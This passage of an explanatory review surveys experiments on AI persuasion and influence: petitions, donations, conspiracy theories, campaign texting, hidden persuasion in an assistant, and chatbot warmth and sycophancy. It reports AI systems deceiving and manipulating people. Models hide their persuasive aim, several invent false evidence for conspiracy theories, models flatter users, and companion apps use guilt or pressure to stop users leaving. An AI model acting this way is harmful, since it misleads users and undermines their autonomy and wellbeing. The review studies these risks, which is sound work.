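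No individual did as well as the AI average. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person.

Coaching improved the debaters' results by one point, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They could chat with the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they did write longer messages and make about 54% more checkable claims.

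The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Without those limits, the AI sent 294 words in under a second, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply.

The experts matched the AI only when it was slowed down, and a campaign using AI would have no reason to slow it down. Even then, the AI was as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, who had been paid to prepare for about 16 hours. The result is more useful as a clue to how the AI persuades.

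Shorter messages have room for fewer claims, and the number per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants rated the slower AI about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of humans and AI systems, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear remaining difference between AI and people.

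That is good evidence that the volume of information matters, but the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reported increase implies that the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. The speed limit also changed several things at once. For example, someone who gets 300 words instantly has less opportunity to think of objections than someone who waits a minute and a half for 50.

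Even if claims do persuade, it isn't clear why. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include one that appeals to a particular listener, or that people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last explanation would make the persuasion less rational than it looks, because people would be responding to the number of claims without weighing them.

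### Getting people to act

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. They hired 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

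The AI was therefore about three times as effective, although the sums were small and the canvassers couldn't paste in prepared answers. They also had to work by text message, without their voices or faces, so the result is better evidence about fundraising by text than on a doorstep.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Participants talked with an AI system for about seven minutes and could then go to a separate web page and sign with their name and email address. The researchers counted participants as having signed only if they completed every step. The control group talked with an AI system about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

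A persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment, in September 2025, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, in March 2026. The researchers changed the instructions and some of the petitions between the experiments, so the increase isn't evidence that AI became more persuasive. Because they had told the models to hide their persuasive purpose, the effect may include some manipulation as well as persuasion.

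Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. They compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. The correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and neither differed reliably from zero. Because the researchers compared groups rather than individuals, a person's opinion could still be related to whether they sign. With so few groups, they could also have missed a moderate relationship. But an experiment that measures only opinions is a poor guide to which chatbot would get people to act.

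All eight strategies led more people to sign. The most effective, which let the model use any combination of the other seven, added 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and where they would sign added 21.2, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6. Presenting facts about the issue had the smallest effect, adding 16.2.

In emotional activation, the model used vivid images and accounts of injustice to arouse empathy and outrage. This strategy ranked between the facts and the growing commitments, so it added between 16.2 and 20.6 points. It did get people to sign, but no better than asking them to make a plan.

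The petition experiments limit the claim that AI persuades by supplying facts. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions, and people who said they had learned more changed their opinions more. But how much people learned was unrelated to how many of them signed the petition. Opinions also changed mostly among people who didn't yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

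Someone who already hates how farms keep pigs doesn't need statistics to be persuaded, but may need a push to fill in a form. Lin and colleagues saw something similar in the American election, where the chatbots changed opponents' preferences and made supporters keener to vote. A campaign might use AI to mobilise its supporters without changing anyone's mind, and an opinion survey would show almost no effect.

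The right facts may still help. In the Save the Children experiment, the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, and it raised far more than the canvassers. But they didn't try any other instruction, so another approach might have raised as much.

### What remains after a month

Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions* that about a third of the change in candidate preference remained after more than a month in the election experiments in the United States and elsewhere. For the *Science* paper, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after one month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. This makes it unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few people would keep that up for a month.

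Most of the remaining effect seems to fade later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, who had tested the debaters, contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about their opinions, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got a new £1 bonus to divide after four and a half months. The researchers could not detect that those who had talked with the AI gave any more than the control group.

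A shift of 1.9 points after so long is notable for a 14-minute text conversation, but it is far too small to support the idea that a single chat converts people. For a campaign, a conversation in the last week before an election would count for much more than one in the spring.

None of these experiments answers the question Barnes raises about trust built over months. The participants talked with a stranger, usually once on each subject. If people had the same conversation every week, the effects might accumulate, or might soon stop growing because they had heard all the arguments.

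### Whether truth protects people

If people are persuaded by facts, true ones might persuade them more, which would give them some protection against an AI that lies. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked with a model that argued for or against the theory.

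In the first experiment, researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9, so its safeguards offered no protection. The true side did better only in the largest changes of mind. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 7% of those who heard the case for it.

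People are apparently bad at noticing false claims while they chat. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

Costello and colleagues then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect on belief fell to 4.6 points when it promoted conspiracy theories, but stayed at about 11 points when it debunked them. The drop was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

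When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect, though few of its claims were now false. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to mention, so a fact-checker who checked each claim would find little to correct. It could say, correctly, that governments have carried out secret medical experiments, and leave the listener to draw a conclusion about the trails behind aircraft. Rand says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

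An instruction to be truthful may not work equally well for every political side. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the chatbots in the election experiments made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing positions. Even if a company gave every campaign the same model and the same instruction, some voters would still hear more false claims than others.

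Companies can do better than GPT-4o's makers did, however. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues compared four newer models and gave all of them permission to invent evidence:

- **Claude Opus 4.6** raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims in favour of them were false.
- **Grok 4**, from xAI, raised it by 20.9 points, with 82% false.
- **Gemini 3 Pro**, from Google, raised it by 16.1 points, with 89% false.
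- **GPT-5.2**, from OpenAI, mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

Of the three models that went along with the request, Claude had the largest effect and made the fewest false claims, which again suggests that falsehoods aren't what makes these models persuasive. GPT-5.2 shows that a company can build a capable model that usually refuses to promote conspiracy theories, but the other three show that companies don't always do so.

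Corrections worked surprisingly well. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned from the researchers that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. One participant's confidence that the government spread chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

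However, this correction came immediately, from a source that knew exactly which false claims the person had heard. Outside an experiment, it's unlikely that anyone could provide such a correction. The experiment doesn't show how well a general warning would work a month later.

People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking cut the share who would post in support of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised that share by less than 9 points even with Claude or Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance. A false belief that people are reluctant to repeat should spread more slowly, although these were mock posts that nobody published.

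### Labels and unprompted slant

Some lawmakers want companies to label text written by AI, hoping readers will be more critical of it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. The increase differed by 0.1 points between messages with the AI label and those with no label, with a margin of error of just under 2 points.

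The researchers chose policies on which few people held firm views, and both labels presented the author as an expert. A label that said only "written by AI" might have a larger effect, especially on a divisive subject. Older readers did respond less favorably to the AI label than to the human one. The experiment dates from July 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

Labels can work when they give readers a reason for doubt. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, which covers two experiments on images, warnings reduced belief in what a post implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph is evidence only if it shows something that happened, so learning that AI made it removes most of its value, whereas the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people also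 became harder to persuade when they heard that a model was politically biased. Telling readers which side a text favors may therefore help more than telling them that AI wrote it.

That is difficult when nobody has chosen a side. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read text from Wikipedia and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write as a historian and teacher, without asking for any slant. All the summaries were factually accurate. The participants then answered related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

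Readers of the default GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia 3.47, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations in the liberal direction, though nobody had requested a slant. When the researchers asked for a liberal slant, the difference from Wikipedia doubled. Summaries with a requested conservative slant moved opinions about as far as the default ones had, but in the conservative direction.

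Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an AI system influencing people without being asked to, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o was trying to influence anyone. It also doesn't show which text was more neutral, because Wikipedia may have its own slant. One of the researchers said in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that such effects are modest but could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is plausible but untested here, because the participants read only two summaries and gave their opinions straight afterwards.

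### Paid attention

All these results come from people who had agreed to take part in a study, most of them for money. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, participants earned about £12 an hour, so the researchers paid roughly £2.80 for 14 minutes of someone's attention.

Participants in the *Science* experiments could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But Tadepalli's complaint about "easy-mode persuasion" still applies, because the participants had all volunteered their attention.

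Paying participants doesn't undermine the comparisons within each experiment, because the control groups and the people who talked with human persuaders were paid too. The results are good evidence that AI is the better persuader by text once someone is listening. They don't show how many people would listen without being paid, which is why an eight-week field experiment matters so much to the sceptics' case. The paid experiments also provide little evidence about AI companions.

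## Whether the effects hold outside experiments

In an experiment, the person is already sitting in front of the chatbot. A campaign has to start earlier, with people who never asked to hear from it, and whatever it achieves has to last until they vote. Multiplying the steps gives a rough estimate of the public effect:

*people reached × share who engage × share who change their minds × share of those changes that last*

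You then subtract whatever effect the other side's messages cancel. Because the steps are multiplied together, one very small number keeps the total small, however large the others are.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), the paper by Zhongren Chen and colleagues behind Simon's cost estimates, divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments with paid participants measure only acceptance, because nearly everyone in them receives the message. In their own experiments of this kind, Chen and colleagues found no evidence that chatbots persuaded better than human campaign material, even when that material was only a 30-to-60-second video. The newer models that beat champion debaters would probably do better, but people would still have to reply to them, which a video doesn't require. Hackenburg and colleagues,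 who ran the contest with the debaters, also caution that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness.

### What campaign texting achieves

Some American campaigns used chatbots to text voters in 2026, so there are real-world figures for the first two steps. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a campaign gives a vendor its speeches, press releases and website, and the AI agent sticks to that material. The agent texts each voter first, and the voter can answer, ignore it or opt out. One vendor, Convos.ai, scores each person who replies on a scale from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work for the campaign).

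Most people who get these political texts ignore them. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, says it sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, got about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

In the American election experiment, about one participant in 25 switched voting intention, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), and a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month. If Vector's 35,000 conversations worked equally well, 1,400 people would change their voting intention and about 470 would still hold their new intention a month later, or roughly one lasting change for every 6,400 texts.

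This estimate needs a lot of assumptions:

- Each conversation is with a different person, and that person can vote in the race.
- People who answer a campaign's text are as easy to persuade as people who signed up for a study. They may be more curious than average, or they may be loyal supporters and angry opponents whose minds no chatbot will change.
- A chat by text works as well as the six-minute conversation in the experiment. Vector says that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay for at least an hour, which should help. On the other hand, it trains its agent in deep canvassing, one of the weaker styles in the British experiments on political issues.
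- Every switch favours the campaign's candidate, and people vote as they say they will. David Rand, one of the researchers, warned that intentions "aren't the same as actual votes".
- The election is a month away. A conversation on the last evening would keep most of its effect.
- The opponent isn't doing the same thing.
- Nobody who ignores the text thinks worse of the candidate for having sent it.

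The last assumption could matter most, because nearly 3 million texts got no conversation. If one in a thousand of those recipients was annoyed enough to switch to the other candidate, the campaign would lose about 3,000 votes and gain 1,400. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how people in the United States and Britain judge this kind of contact, and reports that they judged it more harshly when it used AI and also when it tried to persuade. People can dislike a campaign's methods and still vote for its candidate, so one in a thousand may be too high. But experiments that put everyone in a conversation can't measure this loss. Parsi seems to have taken the risk seriously, since he says he telephoned every voter who expressed concern about the chatbot.

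Disclosing a chatbot's purpose may also make it less persuasive when people do talk to it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some British participants were shown a card before their chat with the chatbot's exact instructions and a notice that it was designed to persuade them. The card cut the average shift in opinion from 12.6 points to 6.3 and reduced the effect for all 60 policies tested. A label identifying the chatbot only as an AI made little difference.

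The estimate also leaves out supporters who might otherwise have stayed at home. The election experiment raised supporters' ratings of how likely they were to vote by about 2.5 points. If half of Vector's 35,000 people already backed the candidate, and those ratings were accurate, the campaign would gain about 440 votes from them, nearly as many as from the lasting switches. Campaigns also get the transcripts and scores, which they can use to decide whom to phone next. Parsi planned to have volunteers follow up the chats by phone. A campaign might therefore find the chatbot worth paying for even if it persuaded nobody.

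### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued unannounced

A chatbot that people already use doesn't have to wait for a reply to a text. It could mention politics whenever the conversation drifted that way, and this is close to what Barnes feared from a trusted assistant. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, describes a preregistered field experiment that tried it with 3,160 people, assigned at random to one of three groups:

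- The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a certain economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of it, without announcing that it was doing so.
- The second group used an ordinary, unmodified chatbot.
- The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

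Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on the same question.

The smaller effect may not differ from zero. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of nearly 0.09 standard deviations either way, although adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow it. By the same calculation, the hidden arguments very probably had a much smaller effect than the open conversation.

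The open conversation worked about as well as we would expect from the laboratory studies, so the experiment doesn't cast doubt on their estimates of what happens once someone is listening. It suggests that the difficulty is reaching people with the argument. Kalla concludes that surveys probably overstate the danger to democracies because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

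How much persuasion the first group received depended on what its members wanted to talk about. Someone who used the chatbot only for recipes and work emails would have heard no argument about economic policy in the eight weeks. The result therefore has two possible explanations. Perhaps only a tenth of the group raised the topic, and the hidden arguments worked on them as well as open ones would have. Or perhaps everyone raised it, but a hidden argument is only a tenth as effective as an open one. Either would produce an average effect of 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found.

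The difference matters for any topic that people bring up constantly, such as health or money. If the first explanation is right, hidden persuasion on those topics could be strong, but if the second is right, it would stay weak however often they came up. There is some reason to expect hidden arguments to be weaker, since a chatbot that has to escape notice can't make as many factual claims as the models in the British experiments did. But both explanations could easily be partly right.

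The comparison may also favour the open conversation because that conversation came at the end. Its effect had less time to fade than any effect the hidden chatbot had in the first few weeks. Most of the effect of a single conversation seems to disappear within months, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.034 might be smaller if Kalla's participants answered again the following spring.

The experiment also covers only economic policy and one chatbot, so the result might differ for an unfamiliar local issue or a little-known candidate. It doesn't test a companion the user has become attached to, or an assistant that openly gives its opinion every week to someone who trusts it. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unknown whether repeated conversations build on one another. Still, the experiment counts against the simplest version of the worry, that daily access to people is enough to change their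 politics.

Hidden steering also worked when participants in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) chose an eBook from a real catalogue. When a chatbot was told to nudge them towards sponsored titles, 61.2% picked one, a much larger share than when the system only displayed the sponsored books. A version told to conceal its purpose also did much better than display alone. Afterwards, the researchers found no clear difference in how willing people were to keep their book rather than trade it for a dollar.

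The shopping task lacked most of the obstacles to influence in Kalla's experiment. Everybody had to talk about books, and few people probably had a settled preference among unfamiliar titles. They also chose immediately, before any influence could fade. An assistant might therefore have much more influence over what people buy than over what they think about taxes. The nearest political equivalent is probably a user who hasn't decided how to vote in a minor race and asks the assistant for advice.

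### What would make the total large

Doubling a texting firm's replies would only double its total, while access to people who already use a chatbot changes the total far more. The table compares Vector's reported figures with hypothetical cases, including an assistant that 10 million voters use.

| Case | People in conversation | Share who change | People changed | Left after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
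| Vector's reported conversations | 35,000 | 4% | 1,400 | 470 |
| Twice as many replies | 70,000 | 4% | 2,800 | 930 |
| Voters as persuadable as in Canada and Poland | 35,000 | 10% | 3,500 | 1,170 |
| Assistant with hidden arguments | 10 million | 1% | 100,000 | Unknown |
| Same assistant, but 2% of users choose an open argument | 200,000 | 21% | 42,000 | 14,000 |

The two assistant rows use Kalla's results and show why a small effect can still matter. One percentage point is tiny in an experiment, but among 10 million people it amounts to 100,000, about 70 times as many as the texting firm could hope to persuade. However, Kalla measured views on a policy, not votes, and the true effect of the hidden arguments might be zero, however many people see them. The last row avoids that problem but depends on getting 200,000 users to have the argument.

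A campaign could put hidden arguments into an AI assistant only if the company that runs the assistant agreed or someone tampered with the model. Millions of users would then have transcripts they could compare, so the scheme would be easier to discover than a batch of text messages. If nobody discovered it, though, no opponent could respond. When two campaigns both hire texting firms, the effects of their messages may roughly cancel out, but a losing candidate can't quickly build a rival assistant with 10 million users.

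Reach also varies widely between countries. Bengio and colleagues say that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but that adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An assistant might therefore reach enough people to affect a national vote in some countries but not in others.

In a very close race, fewer switched votes can change the result. Each voter who moves from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If all 470 lasting switches fell in one district, they would change the margin by 940 votes, enough to reverse a result in which the winner led by 900. But Vector worked for more than one campaign, and if the same switches were spread evenly across ten races, they would change each margin by only 94 votes.

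### The American midterms of November 2026

The midterm elections were the first large test after experiments in 2025 and 2026 had shown what the newer models could do. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found close to 300 AI-generated adverts by the final weekend before the vote on 3 November. Their sponsors, mostly Republican, had spent over $187 million promoting them, up from about $50,000 for such adverts in 2024.

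One of the adverts showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Both men won, in a landslide for their party. Researchers and campaign strategists thought many of the scenes were too absurd to believe, and voters may have come to see the adverts as manipulative.

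Foreign campaigns had trouble finding readers. The research firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. A Russian state-backed operation used fake accounts to publish more than 150,000 posts aimed at American, Israeli and French elections. An Iran-linked campaign published about 100 articles, but most were about relations between Iran and the United States, so the midterms may not have been its main concern. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations probably fail at the first hurdle, which is reaching people. They do better when a celebrity or politician shares their material.

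This fits Simon's view that attention is scarcer than persuasive skill, but it doesn't measure persuasion, because nobody knows how Texas would have voted without the Bible advert. If the advert had cut Talarico's winning margin from 6 points to 4, it would have been quite effective, even though its sponsor would still have lost. But it could equally have disgusted people and lost its sponsor votes.

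The polls' correct prediction of the Democratic win doesn't show whether the adverts had an effect, because pollsters questioned people who had already been seeing them for weeks, and any effect was already in the polls. The $187 million spent on promotion is also a poor measure of how much persuasion AI supplied, since the campaigns would presumably have spent much of it on ordinary adverts otherwise. Adverts made with AI are still one-way messages that people wrote and paid for, so we can learn very little from them about chatbots that can answer objections. The texting campaigns that did use such chatbots were far too small to affect a landslide.

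### Whether an effect could go unseen

Kalla's results came out eight days after Tadepalli's sceptical essay and support it better than the election did. The main reply to Tadepalli is that AI persuasion may have had effects nobody has found, or that campaigns have barely begun to use the methods the experiments describe.

Poor detection is a reasonable explanation for small effects. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that some foreign operations may have escaped notice and that people who were targeted have reasons to keep quiet. Messages in private apps are hard to track, and researchers depend on social media companies for data.

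Even perfect data might not reveal the effect. Suppose Vector had texted a random half of its 3 million people and then learned how all of them intended to vote. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.1 percentage points between the two halves. The 1,400 switches in the estimate above amount to a gap of less than 0.05 points, so the biggest experiment the firm could run on its list would probably not detect them.

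Realistic experiments are also hard to carry out, because people behave naturally only if they don't know they are in one. Asking permission first makes an experiment less realistic, but researchers who don't ask are doing what the research is meant to warn about. In one field experiment on Reddit, since discontinued, AI accounts joined discussions without revealing what they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the tactics those accounts used.

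The argument from slow adoption also has some merit. Katie Harbath, a political consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage". The study in which AI beat champion debaters appeared in June 2026, five months before the vote, by which time many campaigns would already have chosen their methods and suppliers. Spending on AI adverts rose from almost nothing to $187 million within two years, so a quiet election in 2026 is weak evidence about 2028.

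Both replies have limits. Poor detection can hide a half-point shift in a national vote, but the strongest predictions about AI persuasion require a shift closer to ten points, which would be hard to miss. Slow adoption can't explain Kalla's result, because everyone in the first group had the persuasive chatbot for eight weeks. People who cite slow adoption should say by when they expect visible effects, or no election could count as evidence against them. Bengio and colleagues write that evidence about AI risks arrives slowly, which makes decisions hard for governments, because acting before it arrives may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed.

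Texting firms could supply some of the missing evidence fairly cheaply. A firm could text everyone as usual, then randomly split the people who reply, with the agent trying to persuade half of them and telling the other half where and when to vote. If 35,000 people replied and all of them answered a survey afterwards, the margin of error on voting intention would be about 1 percentage point, small enough to detect the 4-point change the election experiment suggests. If only one in ten answered the survey, the margin would be about 3.3 points, and the firm would need several campaigns' worth of conversations to be confident of the answer.

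## How AI systems affect the feelings of individual users

A chatbot can argue about economic policy only when the subject comes up, which may be one reason Kalla's hidden arguments had so little effect. But its tone is part of every reply, including those about recipes and work emails, so it might change how a daily user feels even if the chatbot never argues for anything. Warmth, flattery, memory of personal details and appeals to stay in the conversation could each do this. Experiments so far show fairly clearly that people grow attached to chatbots, but the effects on loneliness and wellbeing are mostly small or absent.

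### Warmth, mirroring and memory

Mirroring means matching the user's mood, such as by answering a sad message gently or a joke with another joke. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found chatbots doing this. Mirroring can arise without anyone planning it, because models learn from human writing, in which people often answer sadness with sympathy. Developers then train the models further on people's ratings of short exchanges. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) argues that such ratings favour warmth because it appeals most at first.

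Models have become warmer. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much they sought a relationship with the user, for example through humour, claims to have feelings and personal disclosures. The scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose by about one point a year.

To test how a model's warmth affects people, the researchers needed models that differed only in warmth. They made five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. To do this, they trained an adjustment to the numbers the model uses internally to represent a conversation, and varied its strength. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

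In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment did not fade in the same way. Averaged over the month, people with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points better understood. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, and the friendliest version put some people off.

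Despite this, the warm and cold groups did not measurably differ in a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. The groups also did not clearly differ in loneliness or social connection. People felt slightly better straight after talking with a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month.

Kirk and colleagues are most concerned about people who want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependence. About 23% of participants showed this pattern, and the warm versions of the AI produced roughly one extra case for every 23 people. But the researchers measured "wanting" by sadness at parting, which does not necessarily indicate dependence and rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

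Developers may build memory into a chatbot only to save users from repeating themselves, but it could also help the chatbot manipulate them. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lonely user whose chatbot has a hidden goal of making people depend on it. The chatbot recalls that the user is introverted and offers to be the one place they come to.

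In the British trial, memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants whose model could draw on their earlier chats rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for a model that could not. They saw it as slightly more like a friend, but their wellbeing was no different, and the trial found no effect on most other measures. Warmth may partly substitute for memory, because even people whose model remembered nothing thought it knew them better when it was warm. Four weeks of short chats may also be too little time for a model to learn much worth remembering.

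### Flattery learned from approval

As Barnes expected, the ratings that favour warmth can also train a model to flatter, even if nobody at the company wants that. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* argues more generally that training can produce manipulation without any malicious instruction.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but on average the models answered that the writer wasn't at fault in 51% of cases.

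In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either took their side or did not. On seven-point scales, those who talked with the flattering version were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A model trained on these participants' ratings would therefore have learned to flatter.

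The size of the harm is less certain. The experiment compared two chatbots, so part of the gap may come from the other version making people doubt themselves. It also measured intentions straight after one conversation, and some people may have apologised the next day anyway.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. In these studies, users of a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they became less satisfied with their dealings with other people. When participants could choose between styles of reply, most chose the sycophantic one, because it made them feel understood rather than because they thought its advice was better.

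Users disagree about whether ChatGPT's flattery is a problem. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses online discussions of it. In about 9% of them, users raised serious concerns, such as that constant validation might encourage someone to cut off friends, while 10% were positive. Some users compared the validation to what a therapist offers, but a therapist would normally also question a client's account, and the worried users complained that ChatGPT didn't.

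### Appeals when a user tries to leave

Some people say goodbye to a companion app before closing it. The goodbye shows that they are about to leave, and a company that earns money from adverts or subscriptions has a reason to want them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a farewell in 12% to 23% of real conversations on three chatbots. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

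They then tested how six companion apps reply to a farewell. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two people read the replies and noted any that used emotional pressure. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did so:

- **PolyBuzz:** 59%
- **Talkie:** 57%
- **Replika:** 31%
- **Character.ai:** 26.5%
- **Chai:** 13.5%

The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental health, produced none in 200 farewells.

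De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the five apps | Seconds stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
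|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something left to tell | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Another 3.2% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye. The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

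All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed for the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics. Guilt explained none of the effect, though several of the messages seem designed to cause it. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations where people wrote back. People repeated that they were leaving in 75% of these, and were polite about it in 43%. Some of the extra messages therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude.

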